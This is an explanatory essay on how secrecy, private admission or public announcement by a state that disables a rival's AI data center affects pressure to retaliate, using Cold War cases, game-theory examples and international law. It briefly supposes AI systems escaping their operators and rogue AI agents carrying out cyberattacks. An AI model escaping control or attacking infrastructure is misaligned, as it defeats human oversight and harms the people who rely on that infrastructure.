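# Secrecy, face-saving and pressure to retaliate after a foreign attack on national infrastructure

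## Hidden, denied and announced attacks

A state that damages another state's infrastructure must decide what to say about it. It can pass the damage off as an accident, stay silent, deny responsibility, admit the attack privately to the other government, or announce it publicly. Scholars of international security disagree about how this choice affects the pressure on the attacked state to retaliate. They draw mostly on secret wars during the Cold War and, more recently, on cyberattacks, but the question now also applies to attacks on the large data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

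Suppose that state A disables a large AI data center in state B. Nobody dies, but the services that ran there stop and customers complain. B's leaders have perhaps a few hours before reporters ask what happened. They have to decide what to tell the public, whether to name A, and whether to retaliate. A *takedown* is the disabling of AI infrastructure, such as a data center, by a foreign state. B is the *host state*, because the infrastructure is on its territory, and also the *target*, the general word for a state that suffers a hostile act.

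### What B notices, what B knows and what A admits

An outage at a large data center is hard to miss, but B may not realize that somebody caused it, because hardware can fail and buildings can catch fire by accident. B may know about the damage for weeks before it recognizes an attack.

*Attribution* means finding out who carried out an act. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026), a study of hostile acts short of open war, the political scientists Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock stress that attribution can be slow or fast, partial or complete, private or public. The attacked country's intelligence service may be sure of the culprit while its government says nothing. The government can have practical reasons for silence, since publishing the evidence might point other intruders to an unrepaired weakness or show the attacker how it was caught.

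*Acknowledgement* is the attacker's admission, in private or in public, that it carried out the act. Only the attacker can make this admission, and it can withhold it even when nobody doubts who was responsible. Iran denied any part in the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, although video footage contradicted the denial. For this reason, Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish uncertainty, which concerns how confident observers are about the culprit, from *deniability*, which is the attacker's political room to disown an act and can exist even when everyone knows who did it.

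Governments have not always distinguished hidden operations from denied ones. In 1948 the US National Security Council combined the two, defining covert operations as those in which American responsibility is not evident to outsiders and which Washington can plausibly disclaim if they are discovered. British officials needed more precise terms by 1964, when their intelligence service and special forces were fighting "secret" wars in Yemen and Indonesia that fooled few people. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) describes how a British committee distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which outsiders would at worst suspect Britain without being able to prove it, from "deniable" ones. There might be arguable evidence of official involvement in a deniable operation, but ministers had to consider it politically feasible to deny complicity in Parliament or at the United Nations.

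Applied to the data center, these distinctions give five cases:

- In an apparent accident, B sees a dead facility and blames a fault.
- In an unattributed attack, B's investigators find sabotage but cannot establish whose it was.
- In a nominally covert attack, the evidence of A's responsibility is plain and A does not acknowledge the act.
- In a private admission, A tells B's leaders that it was responsible, and perhaps why, while saying nothing in public.
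- In an announced attack, A tells everybody.

A *covert action* is an act whose author intends to stay hidden and does not acknowledge it. Apparent accidents and unattributed attacks are usually covert actions. A nominally covert attack may also have been one before its *exposure*, the public discovery of an act that its author tried to hide, but some nominally covert attackers never seriously tried to hide.

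A takedown can therefore move from one case to another, but mostly toward disclosure, because A cannot take back an announcement. If A is silent at first, it can still admit the attack later, as Israel did more than a decade after its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility.

Silence is also different from denial, although writers often group them together. Cormac and Aldrich place acknowledgement and denial at two ends of a continuum, with the refusal to "confirm or deny" between them. Sukin and Hedgecock count silence as an implicit denial but leave to later research whether the two have different effects. The difference matters in practice for A, because a government that has kept silent can later admit the takedown without having lied about it.

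### Who is watching

An attack reveals different things to different audiences. B's leaders are the obvious audience, but they answer to a public that includes nationalists who may treat restraint as cowardice. B's military has its own sources and plans. Allies and rivals of both countries draw conclusions about how much B will tolerate. A's citizens may want to know what their government has done.

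| Case | B's leaders | B's military | B's public and nationalists | Other states | A's public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent accident | A fault | A fault | A fault | A fault, unless their spies know better | An outage abroad, if anything |
| Unattributed attack | Sabotage, with suspects | Sabotage, with suspects | What the leaders release, plus rumor | Sabotage, with suspects of their own | Sabotage abroad, author unknown |
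| Nominally covert attack | A did it | A did it | Strong evidence against A's silence or denial | The same evidence, which they may find it convenient to doubt | Evidence that many will dismiss as hostile propaganda |
| Private admission | A did it, and A's stated reason | Its own findings, plus what the leaders pass on | A fault or a mystery, unless someone leaks | A fault or a mystery, unless someone leaks | Nothing, unless someone leaks |
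| Announced attack | A did it, and A's stated reason | The same | The same | The same | The same |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. President Nasser of Egypt knew about Britain's covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen and sent the people running it a Christmas card. In Indonesia, by contrast, communication within the army was so poor that British raids did not have the deterrent effect Britain wanted. Cormac and Aldrich use both cases to argue that a covert act can carry a message only if the target sees and understands it. In the data center case, A therefore cannot assume that B's leaders know what B's engineers know.

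One statement can also serve several audiences. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance. Officials reasoned that a denial would remove one reason for the Soviet Union to seek a settlement and would let critics at home accuse the government of not backing its words with deeds. Britain ended up hinting at more covert activity than it was carrying out. Discussions of secrecy can easily overlook the attacker's domestic audience, which can give a government a reason to take credit. President Kennedy was astounded when his approval rating rose to 82 percent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba.

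The audiences matter because of *face-saving*, which means avoiding a visible loss of standing. If only B's leaders know that A was responsible, they may be furious, but they can hold back without looking weak because no one else expects a response. Once the public knows, it can see whether they retaliate. If they have already threatened A, they may then face *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers, chiefly at home, for making a public threat and then backing down.

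### How likely a response is, and how severe

*Retaliation* is any hostile act a target takes in response to an attack, whether milder or harsher than the attack. *Escalation* is narrower: a response that crosses a threshold the parties regard as important, such as from cyber operations to armed force. Strategists since the 1960s have pictured the possible responses as a ladder. A simple version for B might have these rungs:

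1. Do nothing, or nothing in public.
2. Protest, privately or before the world.
3. Impose sanctions.
4. Carry out a cyber operation against A.
5. Carry out a limited armed strike.
6. Launch a wider armed attack.

Whether a type of attack counts as escalation depends on how the exchange started. If A disabled the data center with a cyber operation, B would be retaliating in kind with a cyber operation but escalating with a missile. If A used a missile, B can fire one back without escalating in that sense, though a missile exchange is more dangerous than a cyber one.

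So the choice that is less likely to provoke a response can also provoke a more severe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a silent cyber takedown B carries out a cyber reprisal 60 times in 100 and an armed strike once. After an announced takedown, B retaliates only 30 times in 100, but ten of those responses are armed strikes. The silent takedown then leads to about twice as much retaliation but a tenth as many armed strikes. Anyone comparing the two policies has to say whether they want to minimize all retaliation or only armed strikes, and in a confrontation between nuclear powers it is surely the armed strikes.

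Sukin and Hedgecock found a roughly similar pattern among 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Each cadet read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused four military and eight civilian casualties. The researchers randomly varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response. They could do nothing, issue a denunciation, or direct sanctions, a cyber operation or an armed operation at either a state or the insurgents. The study counted moving from cyber to armed force, or from the insurgents to a state behind them, as escalation.

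After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. However, a larger share chose the harshest option after an armed attack than after a cyberattack. When the attacker was the Iranian army, 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7 percent when the attackers were Iranian-sponsored insurgents, although 71 percent of the cadets who read the insurgent version thought the group had strong ties to Iran.

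Someone starting near the bottom of the ladder has more rungs above, which explains part of the first result. The researchers checked this by calculating what random choices would have produced. For attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group, random choices would have led to escalation 43 percent of the time after a cyberattack and 29 percent after an armed one, a gap of 14 points. The cadets escalated 54 and 9 percent of the time, a gap of 45 points, so the pattern is real even if the raw percentages overstate it. A bigger problem with applying the result to the data center is that nobody in the scenario denied or admitted anything. The experiment compares methods that make denial easier with methods that don't, while A has to choose what to say once the method is fixed.

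### Why the question arises for AI

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East during Iran's conflict with the United States. Iranian state media said the one in Bahrain was hit because of its role in supporting American military and intelligence operations. This was an announced attack during open hostilities, so it offers limited guidance on a takedown in peacetime. It also involved a complication missing from the example of A and B. The building stood in one country and belonged to a company from another, so two governments could each regard themselves as the injured party. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which recounts the attack, predicts that such sites will draw more attention from adversaries and notes that they are costly to conceal.

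Analysts have also begun to discuss attacks meant to stop AI projects. Some propose that states deter rival projects by threatening to sabotage them. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. The report's author wanted officials to consider options that included military strikes on Chinese data centers, as Joe Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026).

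A government might take down a foreign data center out of rivalry, or because it fears an AI system that has escaped its operators. In the second case, it could not count on the host state to deal with the system in time. Jeff Colgan, Max Bradley and colleagues write in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that even in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to such a system. They add that in two recent events, on-site backup supplies kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Rob Wasinger and Jianli Yang propose measures that stop well short of acting inside another country. In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026), they want the United States to be able to isolate dangerous foreign AI from American networks and to set up a crisis channel with Beijing. But isolation leaves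 the foreign data center running, and a government that found this intolerable would face the same choice as A.

AI also adds to B's list of suspects. *Infinite Potential* (Gregory Smith, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, reports on four sessions of an exercise in which players, acting as the US president's senior security advisers, faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. After an unexplained failure at its data center, B would have to consider foreign governments, criminals, its own technicians and possibly the AI system running there.

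The case for A staying silent, which draws on the political scientist Austin Carson's theory of secret war, is that B's leaders can let an unacknowledged takedown pass without looking weak. The case for announcing it is that B's leaders will otherwise have to guess who attacked them, why, and what is coming next, and they may guess something worse than the truth.

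## The case for acting quietly

*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) argues that, since the First World War, rival powers that discovered each other's secret military operations have repeatedly helped to hide them. Both governments wanted a small war to stay small, and they found that easier when the public could not see all of it. Earlier research gave two main reasons for secrecy in war. Governments hide troops and weapons so that the enemy cannot prepare, and democratic leaders hide operations from voters who would object. Neither reason explains why an enemy that discovers the secret would help to keep it.

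### How secrecy keeps a war small

In Carson's account, rival leaders all want to avoid large-scale escalation, which he defines as a war that has spread at least across a region, or one in which major powers openly fight each other on a large scale. But hawks at home may push them into it, or each side may misjudge how far the other means to go. Carson thinks secrecy helps with both dangers.

Suppose an outside power sends pilots to fight in another country's civil war. If it sends them openly, newspapers in a rival's capital report it, and politicians there demand a response. Hawks in the intervening country, having seen their government commit itself, may object to anything short of victory. If it sends the pilots secretly, most of these people don't know about the intervention, and leaders on both sides can settle for less without publicly losing face.

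Secrecy reduces misjudgment because it handicaps the government that uses it. Abram Shulsky (2019) explains in a review of *Secret Wars* that a government intervening covertly may have to send a smaller force with a narrower choice of weapons. Supplying that force becomes more complicated, and the government gives up the credit it could have won for openly defending its allies. A government determined to win by any means would be unlikely to accept these handicaps. A rival that detects the operation can therefore infer that the other side cares enough to fight but also wants to limit the conflict.

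The rival then has to decide whether to publish what it knows. Carson calls it collusion when the rival stays silent or denies other people's reports, although the two governments seldom make an explicit agreement. Exposure would embarrass the intervening power but also provoke the rival's own hawks. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, he adds that exposing a breach of a war's limits suggests that a government doesn't care much about them. Shulsky warns that a government that complains loudly and then does little shows that it is weak.

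Carson borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to theater. In this analogy, limited war is a performance for the domestic public. The rival is a fellow actor who can see what happens backstage but has its own reasons for letting the performance continue.

Sometimes a government still refuses to admit an operation after a journalist or a leak has revealed it. Carson argues that this refusal keeps some of its value because the rival can still read it as a sign of restraint. It can also have legal value. Sam Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state won't admit cannot serve as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. If A announced a takedown and defended it as lawful, other governments could later cite the precedent against A.

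Under this theory, A has two reasons to say nothing about the data center. Silence keeps B's hawks uninformed, and it shows B's leaders that A wants to avoid a public confrontation. B's leaders also have a reason to let the public keep believing that the cause was a hardware fault.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

The best-known case comes from the Korean War, in which American-led United Nations forces fought North Korea and, from late 1950, China. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, Stalin had promised the communist side air cover and then had second thoughts. But in November 1950, American pilots began to meet Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters, which were technically better than most of their own aircraft. Soviet regiments flew the MiGs from Chinese airfields in Manchuria.

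John Schuessler, in Stacie Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a collection of reviews, estimates that 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel served in air combat and anti-aircraft roles. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953. According to the Soviets' own records, they brought down 1,097 enemy aircraft.

The Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms, but the Americans found out who they were. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Americans could hear them speaking Russian over the radio and knew that China had no trained fighter pilots. American eavesdroppers heard Soviet ground controllers directing Soviet pilots against American ones, according to a history of signals intelligence that RallyPoint's *Korean War* reproduces. In July 1952, American intelligence analysts estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military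 personnel were physically involved in the war. They concluded that the United Nations and the Soviet Union were fighting a "de facto air war".

Washington told the public nothing about this. The chief of the US Air Force even credited China with the enemy's air power (The Washington Times, 2003). The truth became public only in the early 1990s, when Soviet veterans gave interviews and Soviet archives opened. About a decade later, according to Carson, the US government declassified 1,300 intelligence documents confirming that it had known at the time.

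Winter-Levy notes that the declassified records also show that American policymakers expected covert Soviet and Chinese forces to cause casualties, and then counted those casualties. American leaders knew that a nuclear-armed rival was killing their airmen and chose not to say so. No one has died in the imagined takedown, so B's leaders would have less to overlook.

According to the website Korean War Educator, Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official during the war, said that Washington kept quiet because the public would have demanded retaliation if it had known. Weathersby similarly writes that President Truman went along with the fiction of Chinese pilots to prevent an outcry at home. Carson's theory predicts this motive. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an earlier article on the covert air war, he argues that concealment let both sides exceed the war's declared limits without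 creating pressure to go further.

The documents are stronger evidence that Washington knew about the pilots than of why it stayed silent. Dan Reiter, another contributor to the roundtable, warns that governments that want to keep an operation secret often hide or destroy the records, so historians may be working from an unrepresentative sample. Shulsky suggests a different motive for silence. A government may hide a rival's involvement because the news would frighten its own doves, or its allies, and increase opposition to the war. In the data center case, exposure would make retaliation more likely if leaders are keeping quiet because they fear hawks, but might make it less likely if they fear doves. Nitze's explanation supports fear of hawks as the motive, at least for Korea.

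Secrecy was also only one of the things that kept the war limited. China sent a massive force into Korea, thinly labelled as "volunteers", and Reiter notes that this risked direct American attacks on Chinese territory. The United States still did not carry the war into China on any large scale. Washington could evidently show restraint toward an intervention that everybody could see, and historians cannot observe how it would have responded if Moscow had acknowledged its pilots.

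The pattern also appears in other conflicts. During the Spanish Civil War in the 1930s, Nazi Germany tracked the Soviet Union's covert role and adjusted its own to avoid strengthening hawks in France and Britain. For a time, the United States kept quiet about Iran's covert involvement in occupied Iraq. According to Schuessler, Carson's explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions in the book, both in what governments did and in how they decided to do it.

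### What a secret attack can communicate

The idea that a rival can learn something from a secret operation conflicts with a common view of how governments communicate. On this view, governments have reasons to bluff, so their rivals tend to discount any message that a bluffing government could send just as easily. Audience costs can make a public threat believable, but a covert act creates none, so a rival should learn very little from it.

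Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, disagree. They studied Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan and concluded that the other side could both understand such acts and believe them. It could understand them because states share what they call a basic grammar of covert activity, a common sense of what different moves mean. Lindsey O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, sets out the three kinds of cost that they think make the acts believable:

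- The government spends money and equipment that it cannot recover, which a less committed government would avoid.
- It runs the risk that its rival will respond with something worse.
- Its leader risks political damage at home if domestic opponents of the operation find out about it.

How a rival interprets a covert operation also depends on what it thinks the attacker's alternatives were. If it thinks the attacker could not realistically have acted openly, it will compare the operation with diplomacy or doing nothing and see determination, whereas if it thinks open action was available, it will see restraint. This is how Carson can treat secrecy as evidence of limited aims in one work and of resolve in another, and he would like a rival to see some of each.

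O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive overall but doubts that rivals will read the signal so favorably. Open operations usually involve more of all three costs, so a rival might reasonably take secrecy as a sign of weak commitment. In her research on the Cold War, she counted 66 covert American attempts to change foreign governments and only 6 overt ones. She found that in most of the covert cases, American leaders chose secrecy because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. She also asks how a rival could know that a covert act is meant as a message, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy.

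Her objection is serious for A. B's leaders might conclude that a government too nervous to admit a takedown would also be too nervous to fight over a reprisal, in which case A's silence would encourage retaliation. Some recent history supports Carson. In his reply to the roundtable, he pointed to confrontations between Iran and the United States over the previous year, in which he thought covert responses could suggest a wish to calm things down while open ones seemed to invite a wider conflict. But even if B's leaders read A's silence favorably, they would learn only that A wanted to avoid a public clash, not what A objected to or whether it planned to disable a second data center.

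### Why a leader may concede in private

Face-saving is also central to the study of threats, where scholars have modeled it mathematically. In the usual model, only the government making the threat faces a domestic audience, and the audience costs of backing down make its public threats more believable than its private ones. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Shuhei Kurizaki (2007) gave the threatened government an audience as well. He found that a private threat, though less believable, can be just as effective as a fully believable public one, because a leader who gives way in private escapes punishment at home.

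A simplified version of the game has two players, A and B, who both want something that B holds, such as a piece of territory. They move in this order:

1. A leaves things as they are, threatens B privately, or threatens B publicly.
2. If A has made a threat, B concedes or refuses.
3. If B refuses, A fights or backs down.

The payoffs in this example are invented. The territory is worth 100 to whichever side ends up with it. If the two sides fight, B's average payoff is −50, allowing for its chance of winning. A leader who gives way in public, by conceding to a threat or abandoning one, loses 30 in audience costs, but giving way in private brings no extra loss. Only A knows how bad a war would be for A.

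B therefore must estimate how likely A is to fight. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that A would rather fight than back down quietly. A public threat raises the chance to 80 percent, because some governments that would back down from a private threat would fight rather than lose 30 in front of their own citizens.

| | Private threat | Public threat |
|---|---|---|
| B concedes | 0 | −30 |
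| B refuses and A backs down | 100 | 100 |
| B refuses and A fights | −50 | −50 |
| Chance that A fights | 70% | 80% |
| B's average result from refusing | −5 | −20 |
| B's better choice | Concede | Refuse |

After a private threat, B concedes, because refusing gives it an average of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 and conceding gives it 0. A public threat is more believable, so refusing is more dangerous and gives B an average of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20. But conceding now gives B −30, so B refuses, which makes the public threat less effective than the private one.

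With these numbers, B gives in to a private threat if it thinks the chance of war is above about 67 percent, and to a public threat only if it thinks the chance is above about 87 percent. If private threats usually worked, however, governments with no intention of fighting would make them too, B's estimate would fall below 67 percent, and B would start refusing. Kurizaki claims only that private threats can work even though they are less believable, and he illustrates this with the Alaska-Canada boundary dispute.

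Private threats may be only a little less believable than public ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), a survey experiment with American citizens, found that both convey a willingness to fight, with public threats conveying slightly more. But the participants were judging someone else's crisis, and ordinary citizens may not weigh a private message as a foreign ministry would.

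### From threats to takedowns

Kurizaki's model is about threats. Applying it to an attack that has already happened is an inference that neither his mathematics nor his historical example proves.

In the extension, restraint after an attack is like a concession to a threat. B has lost the data center whatever it does next, so its leaders compare retaliating with holding back. Suppose retaliation gains B 20 because it might discourage another attack, but loses it 35 because of the danger of a longer exchange, for a net payoff of −15. If nobody outside the government knows about the attack, holding back has a payoff of 0, so B's leaders hold back. If the public knows, holding back has a payoff of −30 for them, so they retaliate.

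The parallel is imperfect, and the differences mostly weaken the case for silence. A threatened government knows what the other side wants and can protect itself by conceding. After a silent takedown, B's leaders have already suffered the harm and may not know what they would gain by holding back. If they think that A will strike again unless they respond, they should count the expected harm against restraint. If that harm is 20, and the same 20 is removed from the benefits of retaliation to avoid counting it twice, retaliation is worth −35 and restraint −20. B still holds back if the takedown is secret, though by only 15 points. A public takedown lowers the value of restraint to −50, so B retaliates. If the expected harm from further attacks rises above 35, B retaliates even when the takedown is secret.

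Anger could also lead B's leaders to retaliate, since they may want revenge even if no one else knows about the attack. Secrecy leaves them free to retaliate as well as to hold back. They could answer a secret cyber takedown with a secret cyber operation, and their public would know nothing about either. That may still be acceptable to someone who mainly wants to prevent armed strikes.

### Attacks on a rival's own territory

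Carson himself has identified the largest gap in the case for silence. He wrote about sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in local wars that could plausibly grow into much larger ones. In the 2019 interview, he said that secrecy in other settings, such as peacetime covert action, often has different causes. A peacetime takedown would be that kind of action, and it would target a facility inside the rival's own borders.

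In the Korean War, the leaders of each superpower could tell themselves that the fighting was about Korea. Schuessler argues that Carson's theory relies heavily, and without acknowledgment, on the stakes being moderate. The major powers cared enough about these wars to intervene, Schuessler writes, but could also accept losing them, and he would not expect the same behavior in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replied that the danger of unintended escalation gives leaders a reason to seek control even when everyone can see how destructive a large war would be. His answer explains why B's leaders would want to avoid a war with A, but it does not show that they would accept the loss of an important AI data center without retaliating, particularly if they regarded AI as vital to their country's security.

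The Korean War included one American attack on Soviet soil, in October 1950, when two US jets strafed an airfield about 60 miles north of the Korean border and damaged the aircraft parked there. The pilots had made a navigational error, and the Air Force punished them, so the incident is poor evidence of how Moscow would have treated a deliberate attack that Washington refused to admit.

Carson mentions some closer parallels, including clashes over American surveillance flights into Soviet airspace, fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border before 1969, and the covert conflict between Iran and Israel. In each, he says, rivals detected one another's covert acts and kept them quiet. These cases suggest that rivals can collude in secrecy even when one violates the other's home territory, but they are not among the four wars he studied in depth. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility is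 closer still, because the target was a valuable installation on the rival's soil.

Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer in the roundtable, questions Carson's picture of domestic politics. She writes that he assumes leaders care mainly about the national interest, whereas much other research finds that they care most about staying in power. A democratic leader who responds to a threat only in secret may look passive, and if the story leaks, voters may feel deceived. Carson accepts that he did not develop this problem at length. He suggests that a president could privately brief hawkish legislators about a covert response, so that they would know the government was doing more than it appeared.

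B's leaders avoid the danger Weeks describes only while the outage looks like an accident, because nobody expects them to respond to an accident. If the truth emerges later, they will have to explain both the attack and their silence about it, which could put them under more pressure than if they had announced it on the first day. They also cannot hide the attack from everyone who might demand retaliation. Weeks observes that in autocracies, the leader's key supporters know what is going on even when the public does not. She thinks this makes secrecy easier for autocrats, but if those supporters include hawkish generals, a secret attack would not protect the leader from the people best placed to remove him.

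Reiter points out that covert interventions have to be fairly small, since a government cannot hide a large army, and that small interventions may provoke less retaliation whether or not anybody admits to them. In the data center example, the damage is the same whatever A says. If targets in past cases held back because the operations were small, their restraint is therefore not evidence that A's silence would reduce retaliation.

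Winter-Levy regrets that Carson says little about cyber operations, or about the satellite images, smartphones and amateur investigators that now expose many covert acts. Carson expects governments to rely more on open secrets, which he concedes protect less well against escalation than real secrecy. Benjamin Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, observes that the theory's narrow conditions make it hard to rebut but also confine it to a niche. The theory is easier to rebut when it is applied to a peacetime takedown, which falls outside those conditions.

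Carson also said in the interview that collusion would create a moral hazard even if the theory worked perfectly, because a government that expects its rival to keep quiet runs less risk by intervening and may do so more often. If B's leaders absorb one takedown in silence, A may decide that a second would be safe. Each silent attack might be less likely to escalate than an announced one, but silence could encourage enough additional attacks to increase the total danger.

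## The case for acting openly

One argument for acting openly is that B's leaders might otherwise guess wrong about who disabled the data center and why. Another is that international law often expects a state to give reasons for an act like a takedown. A third is deterrence, since other governments can hardly avoid provoking a second takedown if they don't know what provoked the first.

Much of the recent writing on the sabotage of AI projects responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. The paper predicts that governments would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured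 destruction. Critics have mostly asked whether threats of sabotage would work, but several also discuss what attackers would hide and how targets would respond.

### Stating a purpose and an end point

Suppose A announces the takedown within an hour. It could name the facility, describe the AI system it wanted to stop, say that the operation is over and explain what would make it act again. B's leaders would then have some basis for deciding whether they faced a single attack or the start of a campaign.

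Iran issued a statement of this kind in January 2020, after it retaliated for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani by firing missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. That same night, the Iranian foreign minister wrote that Iran had concluded proportionate measures in self-defense and did not seek escalation or war. The United States responded with sanctions rather than force. The statement may have helped, but it cannot alone explain American restraint, because no Americans had died and Iran had warned the Iraqi government beforehand.

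If A attacked a data center, B could easily misjudge A's aim. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that economic and military power depend so closely on AI infrastructure that an attack on it may seem more escalatory than the attacker intended. A single site might train an experimental model in one hall and run air force logistics in the next. If A cut the power to stop only the experiment, B could not infer that from the outage.

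B has reason to doubt A's promise to stop, because an attacker planning another strike could make the same promise. But a public promise is harder to break than a private one, because breaking it would discredit A with every government that heard it. B can also compare A's statement with the damage. If A says it targeted only one AI system, the claim is more believable when A has left the neighboring data centers running.

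Advocates of quiet action would reply that, on Carson's theory, silence already indicates limited aims. An announcement could also deprive B of a face-saving explanation. Delaney suggests that if the US government slowed its AI development under threat of sabotage, it could avoid looking weak by citing its own safety concerns. B's public would be less likely to believe such an explanation after an announced takedown, and any new safety measure could look like obedience.

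A public ultimatum also commits A's leaders. If B restores the system from a backup within a week, hawks in A will ask why their government tolerates something it called intolerable, and A's leaders may order a second attack to avoid embarrassment. They could reduce this risk by describing what they did without issuing an ultimatum, though B would then know less about how to avoid another attack.

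### What B may imagine

An unexplained failure at a major data center could be the first stage of something larger, and B's leaders may have to decide how to respond before their investigators finish. *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and written in a personal capacity, notes that uncertainty about AI and sabotage could make governments cautious. The same uncertainty could also lead them to assume hostile intent and take risks to prevent a disaster they think is coming.

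Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worried about the second possibility in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They argued that under MAIM, rivals would watch each other's AI development with an intensity close to paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Their main concern was a government that misreads its rival's progress and attacks too early, but a government that suspicious would probably also misread an outage at its most important data center.

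The invented payoffs used earlier for B's leaders can show how much reassurance an announcement has to provide. Retaliation was worth −35 to them. Restraint left them worse off by the harm they expected from further attacks, plus 30 for lost face if the public knew about the takedown.

| What A does | Harm B expects from further attacks | B's loss of face | Value of restraint | Value of retaliation | B's better choice |
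|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, and B fears a campaign | 40 | 0 | −40 | −35 | Retaliate |
| Announces, and B largely believes it | 3 | 30 | −33 | −35 | Hold back |
| Announces, and B half believes it | 10 | 30 | −40 | −35 | Retaliate |
| Announces, and B's public accepts the reasons | 10 | 15 | −25 | −35 | Hold back |

With these numbers, an announcement that doesn't reduce B's loss of face prevents retaliation only if it greatly reduces the further harm B expects, from more than 35 if A is silent to less than 5 once A has explained itself. If the explanation also halves the loss of face, B can expect up to 20 in further harm and still hold back. An announcement is therefore much more likely to work if A's reasons persuade B's citizens as well as its leaders.

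Silence may also lead B to blame the wrong country, a danger the table leaves out. Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect advanced AI to make this more likely because it could mimic another country's coding style, communication patterns and methods of operation. They add that investigators may be unable to attribute an attack at all if a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator carries it out.

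People suspected the wrong attacker long before these systems existed. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, American officials found intruders in military computer networks and suspected Iraq. The culprits were two teenagers in California and an Israeli hacker. In 2018, the hackers who disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that pointed to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

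If A took responsibility for the takedown, it would protect other suspects. It could also prove the claim by giving B details that only the attacker would know, which would help if somebody else had falsely taken credit. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* includes the ability to attribute attacks in a strategy for avoiding war as AI advances.

But the victim did not attack the country it wrongly suspected in either the 1998 or the 2018 case. Doubt about the culprit gave investigators time, and a defender of silence could argue that uncertainty usually has this effect. A government that isn't sure whom to punish has a reason to wait and can use it to justify the delay to its hawks. That justification is weaker if the government expects more attacks or already has one leading suspect.

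The MIRI essay offers some evidence for secrecy from two tabletop exercises, in which players act out an international competition over AI. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly and settled into a stable pattern in which both projects continued more slowly. The author acknowledges that the sample is small. The players also faced no angry citizens, and the pattern was stable partly because neither side had stopped the other's project. If A is trying to shut down an AI system that has escaped control, slowing it down may be useless.

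### Giving legal reasons

A takedown on B's territory would usually break international law unless A had a recognized justification. The three most relevant are countermeasures, self-defense and necessity, and each would require A to disclose something different.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. Article 52 describes what A must do before it acts:

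1. Call on B to end its unlawful conduct or make reparation.
2. Notify B that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate.

In urgent cases, A can skip the second step and take the countermeasures necessary to preserve its rights. The exception does not cover the first step, so A would violate even the relaxed rule if it disabled the data center without ever having complained to B. The first step is required because a countermeasure is meant to get B to comply, and B can't comply with a demand it never received. Article 52 is therefore an argument for telling B, but A owes the notice only to B's government, so a confidential message would satisfy it.

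Some governments do not accept even a duty to give notice in every case. In 2018, the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that Britain did not always have to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because doing so could expose sensitive capabilities. A may find other conditions harder to meet. B must have broken an obligation it owed to A, and running a dangerous AI system may not qualify. Countermeasures also cannot involve force, and their effects should be reversible as far as possible. A temporary shutdown might meet these conditions, but a missile strike would not.

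Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to use force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs, but requires the state to report its measures immediately to the Security Council. The United Nations normally publishes these reports, so A could not report the takedown and keep it secret.

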